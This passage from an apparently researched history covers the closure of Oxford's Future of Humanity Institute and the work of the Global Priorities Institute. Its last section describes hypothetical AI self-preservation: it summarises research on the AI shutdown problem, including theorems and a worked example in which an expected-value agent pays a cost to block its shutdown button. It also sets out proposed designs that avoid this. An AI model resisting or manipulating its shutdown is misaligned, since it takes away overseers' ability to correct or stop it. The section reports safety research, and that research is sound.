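### The governance team and the resignation letter, 2021

FHI tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to make the case for more autonomy to the vice-chancellor, the University's chief executive. FHI staff told Ough that this "did not go down well with Oxford". He places the request before the summer of 2021 but does not give an exact date. It was reasonable to try, since Open Philanthropy had given £13.3 million and could expect a hearing. But the faculty might see a complaint to its superiors as an attack, and FHI would still need its cooperation afterwards.

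The AI governance team, which had grown into FHI's largest, left the University in 2021 to become an independent organisation. Sandberg writes that it left to escape restrictions that the faculty's administration had imposed. FHI lost many people at once, in addition to those it was gradually losing as contracts ended. A team with its own leader and outside funders could escape the freeze by leaving, which was much harder for an individual researcher.

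Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had created the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. Unless FHI had negotiated an exception, the two-year programme was already running down, because it could admit nobody after late 2020 and would have no scholars left by the end of 2022.

Cotton-Barratt explained his decision in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. He praised Bostrom as an intellectual leader but criticised him as a manager. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with his staff. He also thought that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the University, and that this had harmed the institute. Ough, who has read the letter, calls its tone gentle and conciliatory.

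The letter then reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. The faculty now had a written criticism of FHI's management from one of FHI's own senior members. Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had written it in the hope of helping FHI to improve. Bostrom thought he had meant well, but called the letter "a bit of a facepalm" and said it set FHI back administratively by about a year. The estimate can't be checked without knowing what Bostrom and the faculty were negotiating at the time, but it suggests that he still hoped in 2021 to get the restrictions lifted.

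Bostrom's estimate of the damage is a judgement about how other people reacted, whereas Cotton-Barratt was describing a manager he had worked under. Cotton-Barratt wrote his criticism long before FHI closed, so hindsight about the closure cannot have shaped it.

### Singh's departure and the collapse of FTX, 2022

Tanya Singh had held several senior administrative jobs at FHI and had at times been Bostrom's assistant. Bostrom recalls in Sandberg's report that she worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. Flynn, who was there, insisted in the online discussion that this was no exaggeration, and added that such work had badly damaged some administrators' health and family lives. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed, and criticized FHI itself for praising people who worked absurd hours instead of fixing the problem that made the hours necessary. He wrote that FHI could have fixed it during his time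 there.

Singh left in June 2022. By then, Ough reports, FHI had shrunk to the size it had been when Singh arrived in 2017. Singh had handled much of FHI's business with the University, but because the institute depended on the faculty for staff, it could not simply advertise for a successor. The faculty lent it a part-time administrator, who covered only a fraction of Singh's hours.

That summer many people at Trajan House hoped for a new donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism and was planning to give large sums to longtermist projects. FHI staff were among those who travelled to see him and his colleagues in the Bahamas. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant", although Toby Ord was apparently reluctant to get involved.

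It is unclear how much this money could have helped FHI as an Oxford institute. FHI already had money it could not spend and was under a fundraising freeze. A new donor could have paid for researchers to work elsewhere, or for projects outside the University, but a larger balance in the faculty's accounts would not have filled any posts. FTX then collapsed in autumn 2022, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers. Ough dates the collapse to October, but the company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The scandal damaged the reputation of effective altruism and of groups close to it, including FHI.

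Hammond told Ough that by this time FHI seemed to be "dying a slow death". Its seminars and social gatherings were becoming less frequent, and senior staff came to the office less often than before the pandemic.

### The 1996 email and the investigation, 2023

On 9 January 2023 Sandberg posted on Twitter a document by Bostrom headed "Apology for an Old Email". Bostrom had written the email in 1996, when he was 23, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. In a discussion about offensive ways of communicating, he gave as an example a crude statement that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He said that he did not dislike Black people or think that anyone should treat them badly, then used a racial slur to illustrate how he expected most people to interpret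 the statement.

Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, had found the email. Bostrom learned that Torres was about to publish it and published it first. In his apology he completely repudiated the email and said he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, food and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. He did not say whether genes contribute to such differences between groups, which he called outside his expertise. Torres and other critics saw the email and the apology as evidence that longtermism had roots in eugenics. Some of Bostrom's colleagues also disapproved, and one former member of FHI told Ough that the apology was "insensitive".

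The University suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff asked the University what would happen to the institute, but it refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. For up to seven months, therefore, nobody at FHI could negotiate with the University on the institute's behalf, or argue for renewing any contracts that expired in that time.

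In August 2023 a University representative told Bostrom that the University did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views, and that it accepted his apology as sincere. He returned to his duties, but the finding did not settle FHI's future or lift the restrictions on hiring.

### The attempts to save the institute

FHI's senior staff discussed several ways out during these years. Ough gives no dates for the individual plans, but he describes four of them.

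One option was to appoint a chief executive to run the institute while Bostrom continued to direct the research. This would have dealt with the problem Cotton-Barratt described, since the chief executive would have had the time and inclination to manage relations with the University. But the faculty would still have had to approve appointments, including the chief executive's.

FHI also considered moving to one of Oxford's colleges or to the Faculty of Physics. Either move would have kept the Oxford name and given FHI a different host. The talks with the physicists went far enough that, when they failed, FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the plan. Ough reports this suspicion but offers no evidence for it. The physicists may have had their own doubts about taking on a group with few physicists and a long record of administrative disputes.

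The last option was to leave the University, as the governance team had done. That would have ended the faculty's control, but the staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford, whose name helped them attract researchers and get a hearing from governments. Bostrom's remark about pulling the plug in 2019 or 2020 suggests he later thought they had waited too long. In those years FHI was near its peak of about 40 people and had more to take with it.

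At least some preparation for work outside the university had begun by the summer of 2023. A commenter under Sandberg's report found that the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where Bostrom now works, had registered as a company in August 2023. The investigation cleared him that same month, and the faculty had not yet made its decision on the remaining contracts. The registration doesn't prove that Bostrom had given up on FHI, since setting up a company is a cheap precaution.

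### The final months

In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Sandberg both attribute this decision to the faculty. Under the freeze, FHI had been able to negotiate exceptions, but now it could expect to have no staff once the existing contracts ended. The University's normal procedure for ending a fixed-term contract begins at least four months before the expiry date, so an announcement in late 2023 is consistent with a closure the following April.

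Hammond heard about the closure in March 2024 from a University IT worker, who came to his desk in Trajan House and told him he would have to give back his computer. Hammond told Ough he wasn't even surprised to learn it that way. Bostrom was in the Alps, working on a book. He later said the news was a relief, because he had imagined the faculty would let FHI "bleed out". He seems to have expected people to leave one by one as their contracts expired.

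Sandberg had time to prepare. The University's online archive received his final report on 12 April. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a post on his personal website, he describes handing in his laptop and feeling that he had lost part of his "extended mind". FHI closed on 16 April, and University staff told the other organisations in Trajan House that they could not use the empty room.

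Accounts of who closed the institute differ. The Oxford Times, a local newspaper, reported that the faculty shut it down. Cherwell attributed the closure to the University in its headline, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, and reported that Bostrom blamed the University and the faculty in particular. The University's statement, which Ough reproduces, refers to the University's "governance processes" and says that "the decision was made", without naming the body that made it.

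There were probably two decisions. FHI's former staff consistently attribute the decision on contracts to the faculty, and that decision was enough to end the institute in practice. The University's reference to its governance processes suggests that a higher body, perhaps the Humanities Division, approved the formal closure later, when the remaining staff already knew that the faculty would not keep them.

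## Why the Future of Humanity Institute was closed: the rival explanations

There are five main explanations for FHI's closure. Its leaders mostly blame a rigid or hostile faculty, while some of their former colleagues blame FHI's own conduct. Other explanations are that the faculty and the institute disagreed about what counts as good work, that FHI outgrew its host, and that scandal damaged its reputation. Several of these could be true at once, and different ones may explain the freeze in 2020, why nobody settled the dispute, and the final decision to close.

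### What Oxford has said

The University has never publicly explained the closure. In April 2024 a spokesperson told Cherwell that closing FHI had been a "difficult decision", said the institute had made "an important contribution to the study of the future of humanity", and thanked the research team.

Ough later received a different statement, in which the University wrote that "we regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research" as part of its governance processes, and that after doing so, "the decision was made to close" FHI. The University recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and thought researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue it.

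The word "structures" suggests an organisational reason, but the University did not say what was wrong with FHI's structure. It did not mention the freeze or the contracts, so it has neither accepted nor disputed FHI's claim that the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money. The praise is weak evidence of what Oxford thought of the research, because a university has little reason to criticise an institute it is closing. Timpson, the faculty's chair, declined to comment to Ough.

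Bostrom gave a more specific reason, telling Ough that the University had said it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He also asked whether the 1996 email had anything to do with the decision, and the University said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him, but this is his own account of a conversation or letter, and it isn't known who at Oxford gave him the reason.

### A rigid or hostile faculty

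Sandberg and Bostrom both blame the faculty. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Cherwell quotes Bostrom on a "pressure to conform". Flynn, the administrator who dealt with the 308 emails, wrote in the online discussion of Sandberg's report that "FHI died because Oxford killed it."

A rigid faculty would apply the same slow rules to everyone, which would hurt FHI more than most because it wanted to move quickly, while a hostile faculty would make special rules for FHI. The slow handling of appointments and grants is good evidence of rigidity. But FHI had worked under Oxford's rules since 2005 and had grown to about 40 people, so rigidity alone doesn't explain why the faculty imposed a freeze in 2020.

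Hostility could explain the closure, and a ban on raising money is unusual enough to look deliberate. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, his book's chapter on FHI, Ough (2025) reports that one former member wondered whether the institute had become a target of jealousy, since academics often compete for a fixed amount of status. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that shared Trajan House with FHI, thought the University had a "weird beef" with effective altruism that came from a personal grudge. These are guesses about other people's motives, made by people who sympathised with FHI. No email or minute has come to light in which anyone at the faculty said they wanted to get rid of the institute.

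FHI's defenders also find the faculty's behaviour puzzling because it seems to go against the faculty's own interests. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, one participant asked why FHI, which brought Oxford money and prestige, needed to manage the relationship at all. Another replied that Oxford had given FHI prestige, not the other way round. Cotton-Barratt answered that FHI had gained prestige from Oxford but would give back more in the long run.

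Even if Cotton-Barratt is right, the Faculty of Philosophy may have received little of the benefit. FHI's grants were for FHI's own work, so they would not have helped the faculty hire, for example, a lecturer in ancient philosophy. The faculty's administrators still had to process FHI's appointments. The faculty could have decided, without any ill will towards FHI, that the institute's benefits did not justify the administrative work.

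### FHI's own conduct

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined FHI as an administrator in 2011 and stayed for four years, has given the most detailed criticism of it. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he wrote that he would expect the biggest single cause of the outcome to be Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship. He later said that he had copied the phrase from the question he was answering and would normally have put it more gently, but he stood by the claim.

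His best evidence is a story about the faculty's head of administration. When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived, people at FHI regarded this man as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Skipping these steps had caused the administrator a great deal of extra work. After that, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. He once worked on Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

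This is Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of his own success, but it is more informative than most of the evidence because so little else changed. Bostrom was still the director, the rules were the same and FHI's research was no more conventional, but FHI dealt with the faculty differently and relations improved. However, FHI was much smaller then, and Ó hÉigeartaigh left about five years before the freeze. He accepted that by the later years both sides were probably too entrenched for this approach to work.

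Other former colleagues criticised Bostrom's management. Carla Cremer, once a research scholar at FHI and now a critic of it, told Ough that Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden signs that things were going wrong. She thought stubbornness was good in a philosopher but might be bad in the head of an institute that has to deal with politics. Brundage, another former FHI researcher, doubted Bostrom's value as a manager, but added that he might have spoken too strongly about the years before he arrived. He complained that nobody had added a paper to FHI's publications page for a whole year. If he meant 2022, the complaint is unfair, because FHI lost the ability to update its website that year. But he also mentioned a news banner that was six years out of date.

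Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter, which the faculty eventually saw, supports these criticisms from inside the institute. However, a former member of staff told Ough that Bostrom was "an extreme stickler for rules", contrary to what people thought. The remark was about his obeying the terms of his suspension in 2023, though, and he could still have neglected the faculty's paperwork in earlier years.

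In a section headed "Where we failed", Sandberg concedes part of the case, writing that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to form a stable relationship with the faculty. He says it also made "serious missteps" several times in communicating with other parts of the University, because it misjudged how people there would take the message. He thinks the two sides had come to reason and communicate so differently that misunderstandings multiplied.

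This admission is more credible because Sandberg was writing in FHI's defence. But he doesn't describe any of the missteps, so readers can't tell how serious they were. He also attributes the freeze to the faculty and never calls it a reasonable response to FHI's failings.

The publicly known offences seem too small to explain what followed. An employer may fairly object to unauthorised email accounts, missing risk assessments and an uncancelled SIM card, but these are strange grounds for stopping an institute with millions of pounds from hiring anyone. An anonymous participant in the discussion of Sandberg's report asked what problems could have prompted such an unusual step, and why the two sides could not resolve them in the next two or three years. Perhaps the small irritations added up, or perhaps the faculty had a more serious complaint, though nobody has produced evidence of one.

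Some of FHI's admirers think its stubbornness was worth the trouble it caused. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that similar institutes had given in to academic pressure and that Bostrom's refusal to compromise had kept FHI original. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had gone on to help run two such institutes at Cambridge, agreed that Bostrom was often right to protect FHI's intellectual independence, but thought most of the quarrels had little to do with it. He said Bostrom was stubborn about everything from fonts to expensive cups, and argued that people with unusual ideas should try to be easy to deal with in other ways.

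The small disputes support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. FHI could have used Outlook, for example, without giving up any of its ideas about superintelligence. The rules on appointments support it less clearly, because they affected who could do the research. Habryka moved some way towards Ó hÉigeartaigh's view after talking privately to other people who had worked at FHI. He accepted that a lack of empathy and practicality towards the University had hurt both sides.

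Flynn still blamed Oxford more, but he urged people to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's experience seriously. Flynn had done the same job of managing relations with the faculty, and he compared it to being caught between two belt grinders, one bigger than the other, implying that some of the pressure came from FHI.

### Different measures of good work

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, gave Ough a less personal explanation. He said the faculty's "currency" was widely cited, peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough thinks the mismatch grew as FHI became better known and its funders placed fewer obligations on it.

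The unilateralist's curse is a good example of the kind of idea FHI valued. It is one of fourteen contributions that Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, listed in the discussion of Sandberg's report. If five laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. A laboratory that is alone in wanting to publish should therefore treat the others' restraint as a warning. An official who regulates such laboratories could use this idea immediately, but a philosopher on an appointment panel would want to know where it was published and whether other philosophers thought it was important.

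Another participant replied that, to an ordinary philosophy faculty, Moorhouse's list would look like very few papers for nearly two decades of work. That judgment is unfair to FHI, since the list was a selection of its best ideas, and in its early years the institute reported 40 journal papers in less than two years. But many of its papers were about insurance, biology or AI, for which a philosophy faculty might well have given little credit.

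The faculty may also have thought that some of FHI's work was poor, as Cremer did, though there is no evidence that it shared her view. She told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to people's understanding of global risk. She objected that FHI treated AI, pandemics and other dangers as separate problems, and thought researchers should study the institutions that make many of them more likely. Factory farming, for instance, makes diseases more likely to spread from animals to people, and better protective equipment only limits the damage afterwards. This is a reasonable disagreement about priorities, and FHI usually replied that a small institute could not expect quick results from studying such broad causes.

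A difference in standards doesn't easily explain a freeze. If the faculty thought a candidate's papers were weak, it could refuse that candidate without stopping FHI from applying for grants. The difference had also existed since the beginning, although it was smaller when FHI depended on academic funders and had to write for them.

The faculty does not seem to have objected to the subject either. According to Ough, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty within four months of FHI's closure and promised "big-picture thinking about a future of AI". Ough assumes that the University designed the lab to replace FHI, though he offers no direct evidence. He notes that its staff were entirely new and that it focused much more on classical philosophy. If Ough is right, the faculty was willing to host research on the future of AI when researchers approached it in a way philosophers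 recognised, as one would expect if Bowerman's explanation is correct.

### An institute too big for its host

Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it, attracted more money and attention, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. He gives no staff figure for the faculty, and the size comparison must depend on how one counts the many Oxford philosophers who also hold college posts. But FHI was a large group for a philosophy faculty to manage.

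Sandberg gave a similar explanation in a personal essay after the closure. He compared Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes where colourful fish can hide. In his view, FHI outgrew its hole and had to either stay exposed or enlarge the hole and upset its neighbours.

The timing supports this explanation, since the freeze came soon after FHI reached its peak size. Both sides seem to agree that the faculty was overstretched. Sandberg himself mentions its "limited faculty administrative capacity for hiring". The ban on fundraising also fits this explanation, because every new grant would have meant more posts to fill.

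But FHI had plenty of money, and it isn't clear why some of the unspent grant could not pay for more administrators in the faculty. The terms of the grant may have ruled this out, or the faculty may not have wanted to expand its office to serve an institute it found difficult.

Size is a much weaker explanation for the closure itself. By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. If 40 people were too many for the faculty to manage in 2020, the much smaller institute of 2023 should have been easier. Each FHI appointment may have taken more work than usual because the institute did not follow the normal procedures. Ó hÉigeartaigh's story about the head of administration shows that this happened at least in 2011. If this explanation is right, the complaint about a lack of "operational bandwidth" was partly about FHI's conduct.

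### Scandal and reputation

Newspaper coverage encouraged readers to connect the closure with scandal. Cherwell's headline quoted Torres's phrase "eugenics on steroids". Its report also covered the 1996 email, the fraud at FTX and Torres's description of FHI's work as a "noxious ideology". Ough points out that the Guardian's headline called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" on the basis of a single donation. None of this is evidence that anyone at Oxford closed FHI to protect the University's reputation.

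The scandals cannot have caused the freeze, because it began in 2020, about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before the email became public. They might have influenced the final decision, since the faculty announced within a few months of the end of the investigation into Bostrom that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The University's denial that the email mattered is only modest evidence against this, because the University had just cleared Bostrom and would have found it very awkward to say that it was closing his institute over the same email.

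The FTX scandal is less likely to have been decisive. It affected GPI at least as directly as FHI, because GPI employed MacAskill, a friend of Bankman-Fried and one of the founders of effective altruism. Yet GPI stayed open for more than a year after FHI closed. GPI's survival is only weak evidence about the role of the email, which concerned Bostrom alone.

### Why the Global Priorities Institute could still hire

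GPI shared a faculty, a building and some funders with FHI. A researcher who joined FHI in October 2021, apparently on an offer made before the freeze, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that GPI kept recruiting long after FHI had to stop. According to this researcher, FHI tried to recruit new research scholars in January 2021 but could not. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant for the scholars programme that April, but FHI still could not admit anyone.

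Another participant suggested that FHI's hiring restriction was just part of a general pause on hiring during the pandemic. That might explain a few months of delay in 2020, but it cannot explain a restriction that lasted for years at FHI while a neighbouring institute was making appointments.

The same participant claimed that GPI bypassed the faculty with help from the Forethought Foundation, an outside charity. The FHI researcher replied that, as far as they knew, most or all of GPI's staff were University employees. Neither produced records. The researcher shared a building with GPI's staff and could see new colleagues arrive, but may not have known how the University had approved their posts.

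If the researcher is right, the problem was specific to FHI, and the faculty had no general ban on hiring with outside money and no policy of depriving longtermist research of resources. Ough describes GPI as less zany and more academically legible than FHI, so GPI's hiring fits the explanation that the faculty valued conventional papers. GPI's hiring also fits the criticisms of FHI's management, since GPI had different leaders. If GPI made fewer demands on the faculty's administrators, its hiring also fits the explanation based on size.

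The faculty could have been hostile to FHI alone, so the comparison with GPI does not disprove hostility. The two institutes also differed in leadership, research and history, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. FHI became much smaller after 2021 without regaining its freedom to hire, which is some evidence that size was not the only problem.

### The freeze, the stalemate and the closure

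FHI's growth after 2018 best explains the date of the freeze. The institute's management and unusual standards were much the same in 2015, when it could still hire. The change of chair in 2018 may also have contributed. Bad relations probably made the effect of FHI's growth worse. Overloaded administrators may find time for colleagues they trust, but by then few people in the faculty would speak up for FHI.

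The administrative burden was falling as people left, so it does not explain why the freeze was not lifted. In a resignation letter of August 2021, a senior researcher, evidently Cotton-Barratt, blamed the freeze on an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty", according to the researcher who had joined that autumn. Ó hÉigeartaigh compared the relationship to a failing marriage in which each side saw everything the other did in the worst light. He thought Oxford had also behaved very badly at times, though not much worse than one should expect from such a large, old institution. He was still trying to help find a solution in 2022.

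On this view, the faculty's hostility and the institute's poor management both contributed to the closure. Each side's actions could make the other less cooperative, and FHI's appeal to the vice-chancellor probably had that effect on the faculty. Bostrom's suspension in 2023 then made a settlement harder, even if nobody at Oxford held the 1996 email against the institute.

According to Ough, Toby Ord told colleagues at a farewell gathering in a pub that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause would have been enough to bring it about. That seems true of the final decision. By late 2023 FHI had few staff, no freedom to recruit and a host that had stopped trying to keep it open. The University did not need a strong reason to close an institute in that state. Lack of operational capacity may have been its sincere reason in 2024, but that would not explain the earlier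 freeze, which had already done most of the damage.

### Documents that would settle the matter

Most of the remaining questions are about what people at Oxford wrote at the time. The most useful papers would be these:

| Document | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Faculty and divisional minutes and emails from 2020 | Who ordered the freeze, for what reasons and after what warnings |
| The faculty's review of FHI in early 2022 | Which faults the faculty found, and whether FHI could have had the freeze lifted by correcting them |
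| Requests for posts at FHI and GPI from 2018 to 2023 | Whether the faculty treated similar requests differently |
| Letters about moving FHI to the Faculty of Physics | Whether the Faculty of Philosophy obstructed the move |
| The proposal to close FHI and the record of its approval | Which body took the decision, and whether it discussed the email or FTX |

The researcher who joined in October 2021 is the source for the 2022 review, but never heard its outcome. An email from the faculty to FHI's staff gave the researcher the impression that the review was of FHI in particular, not a routine exercise for every department. The review is probably the most valuable document, because the faculty carried it out after imposing the freeze but before the FTX and email scandals, so any complaints in it would have nothing to do with either. Oxford is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so anyone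 can ask for these papers, but the University could withhold much of their contents under the exemptions for personal data and internal advice.

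## Research fitted to academic standards: the Global Priorities Institute and its closure

FHI's researchers published in journals when the topic was suitable, but GPI built its whole strategy on journal publication. It opened in 2018 in the same Faculty of Philosophy and planned to work closely with Oxford's economists, according to the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*. GPI wanted academics at other universities to take up its questions, and few academics can spend years on a question if they can't publish the answer. Its researchers therefore looked for problems that philosophers or economists would recognise as part of their own subject.

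### How GPI made its questions legible

Few questions about the distant future start out in a form that an academic discipline can judge. The doomsday argument, for example, sounds like a prediction. Suppose about 100 billion people have lived so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you think of yourself as a random member of everyone who will ever live, you are 1,000 times more likely to have your particular place in the birth order if the total is 200 billion. So if the two totals seemed equally likely at first, the odds become 1,000 to one in favour of early extinction.

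Teruji Thomas of GPI turned this into a question about probability. The philosopher David Lewis held that your confidence that an event will happen should usually match its known chance, so you should be 50 per cent confident that a fair coin will land heads. Thomas developed a version of this principle that also works in some awkward cases, and used it to argue that the doomsday argument fails. A referee can check his reasoning without an opinion about when humanity will end.

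Philip Trammell did something similar in economics. Economists have long studied how people pay for public goods, such as lighthouses, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays. Trammell considered funders who differ in how much they value the future, and found that patient funders often invest everything for long periods while impatient ones pay for the good. This matters to a philanthropist because £100 that earns 5 per cent a year becomes about £1,150 in fifty years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* summarises both papers.

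GPI also published research agendas to tell outside academics which problems it thought important. The first came out in December 2017, before the institute formally opened. In November 2024, GPI replaced a joint agenda for philosophy and economics with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology. The philosophy agenda covered the long-term future, minds and wellbeing, advanced AI, and how to set priorities in general.

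### Papers, workshops and students

GPI's researchers usually released a draft as a working paper before sending it to a journal, which was useful because peer review is so slow. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Global Priorities Institute* gives dates for many of the drafts. Christian Tarsney's paper on whether anyone can predictably improve the far future was available in April 2020, but *Synthese* did not publish it until 2023. Greaves and MacAskill released "The Case for Strong Longtermism" in 2019, and the final version came out as a book chapter in 2025. A researcher on a three-year contract could easily have left before the published version of a paper appeared.

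In the year to late 2021, GPI's researchers wrote seven working papers on its central topics, had seven papers newly under review at leading journals, and had two accepted. GPI then had 15 full-time researchers, although some had only just arrived. FHI's four early researchers had published much faster, though the two records are not strictly comparable because GPI counted only papers central to its mission. Still, an institute that aims at the most selective journals must expect to publish fewer papers and wait longer for them.

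GPI was no better than FHI at measuring whether it was succeeding. It admitted that it relied on crude indicators, such as the number of papers published regardless of their quality or importance. It began to design better indicators in 2021, but stopped when its research manager resigned. Anyone could check GPI's count of papers, unlike the score on Bostrom's whiteboard, but the count did not measure whether a paper had changed what donors or governments did.

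The institute worked hard to recruit outsiders. In the same year it held three online workshops, attended by 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside GPI, 48 of whom presented research. Another 26 early-career researchers spent four weeks on projects related to its agenda. GPI also planned a collection of essays on longtermism for Oxford University Press, and 29 of the 33 promised chapters were by outside authors.

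GPI held 20 academic workshops over its lifetime, according to its *History of GPI*. It also hosted annual lectures in memory of the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. Its predoctoral programme in economics gave graduates research experience before they applied for a doctorate, which is now a common route into the best economics departments. GPI lists 14 placements, including Stanford, MIT, Chicago and the London School of Economics. The list does not show how many people took part in the programme or how many still study global priorities.

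### Money and a change of director

GPI began with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists, presumably Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria, whom the University of Oxford thanked alongside Open Philanthropy in *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018). Open Philanthropy's initial grant paid for three early-career researchers, two administrators, a larger office, visitors and seminars, according to its *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* (2018). Open Philanthropy added to the grant in 2019, which probably explains why it lists the amount as £2.4 million.

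Five more awards followed. Open Philanthropy's list of its grants to GPI, *Global Priorities Institute*, gives the amounts in dollars, and individual grant pages provide most other details.

| Award | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3.11 million | Five years | General support |
| April 2020 | $3.30 million | Not stated | More early-career researchers |
| June 2021 | $3.33 million | Four years | General support |
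| August 2022 | $2.30 million | Two years | General support |
| February 2023 | $2.51 million | Not stated | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3.08 million | Not stated | Operational costs |

The total is about $17.6 million, similar to what FHI received from the same funder. GPI could grow steadily because its money came in six moderate awards over nearly six years, whereas most of FHI's came in one very large grant. GPI hired four researchers in autumn 2020. It also began a recruitment round that autumn, which led it to issue contracts to three more philosophers while FHI's freeze was starting.

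The last two awards also bear on the claim that an outside charity helped GPI avoid the faculty's bureaucracy. Good Ventures, the foundation that finances much of Open Philanthropy's giving, reports in *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2023)* (2023) that the February 2023 grant went through the Effective Ventures Foundation. Open Philanthropy divided the October award between that charity and the University. Effective Ventures was then the legal home of the Forethought Foundation, the charity named in the original claim. GPI therefore had some money outside the University's accounts, at least for operations. But both grants came more than two years after FHI's freeze began, so they can't explain how GPI hired in 2020 and 2021.

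Greaves stepped down as director in 2022, and Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, succeeded her. Vivalt had spent years comparing studies of aid programmes, such as bed nets and cash transfers, hoping to find the best ones, and found that results varied greatly from place to place. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she inferred that it must be even harder to know what to do in fields with less evidence. She wanted more research on decisions under uncertainty, more empirical economics, a larger network of outside economists, and a move into psychology.

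By late 2024 she went further, describing GPI's own economics and psychology teams as small outposts and saying that most of the work they supported took place at other universities. GPI supported this work mostly with ideas, discussions and meetings rather than money. She argued that academics are scattered because universities want a variety of specialists, and that even GPI's junior researchers would eventually take jobs elsewhere. A successful institute would therefore have most of its influence through outsiders.

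This was a sensible way to build a field, but it may have weakened the case for keeping the institute. If most global priorities research happens elsewhere, a funder can reasonably ask why it should pay for a centre in Oxford. Vivalt would presumably have answered that someone has to organise the workshops and start the conversations.

### The shutdown problem

Elliott Thornley's work on the shutdown problem is GPI's best example of a speculative AI question in academic form. Thornley, a philosopher at GPI, asked how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard, since a machine that does nothing would easily meet the others. Armstrong had worked on the same problem at FHI in 2010, when he proposed utility indifference.

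Thornley proved three theorems about the shutdown problem in "The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. They imply that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to control whether the shutdown button is pressed, even when this requires a sacrifice. More patient agents will sacrifice more to avoid an early shutdown, because they care more about the distant future and so have more to lose.

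Indifference is fragile because it holds only when the payoffs balance exactly. Suppose an agent collects coins, and is indifferent between shutting down early with five coins and running for longer to collect eight. If the longer run instead offers nine coins, the agent prefers it and has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If the longer run offers only seven, the agent prefers to shut down early and has a reason to press the button itself.

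Decision theorists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's solution, set out in a separate working paper, is to give up this assumption. People's preferences often seem incomplete. Someone who can't decide between two careers may still be undecided after one employer adds £100 to the salary, even though the £100 would decide the matter if they valued the two jobs exactly equally. Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers nine coins to eight in a long run, but has no preference between a long run and a short one, however many coins each offers.

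In a 2025 paper, Thornley argued that an agent of this kind, if it also meets some other conditions, will ignore the probability of shutdown when it chooses what to do. An invented case makes the difference clear:

| | Value if it shuts down early | Value if it keeps running | Chance of early shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 10 | 50 per cent | 7.0 |
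| Block the button, at a cost of 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 per cent | 8.4 |

An ordinary agent that maximises expected value blocks the button, because 8.4 is more than 7. Thornley's agent compares the outcomes case by case. Blocking the button gives 3 instead of 4 in one case and 9 instead of 10 in the other, so the agent leaves it alone.

A well-known objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to make trades that leave it worse off. An agent with no preference between a long run with eight coins and a short run with five might trade the first for the second, and then trade the second for a long run with seven coins, which it likes less than the long run with eight. If capable agents learn to avoid such losses, training might remove the gaps in their preferences that Thornley relies on. One reply is that an agent can avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one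 it has already turned down. Adam Bales, another philosopher at GPI, argued in *Philosophical Studies* in 2023 that the need to avoid exploitation does not force an advanced AI system to behave like a maximiser of expected value.

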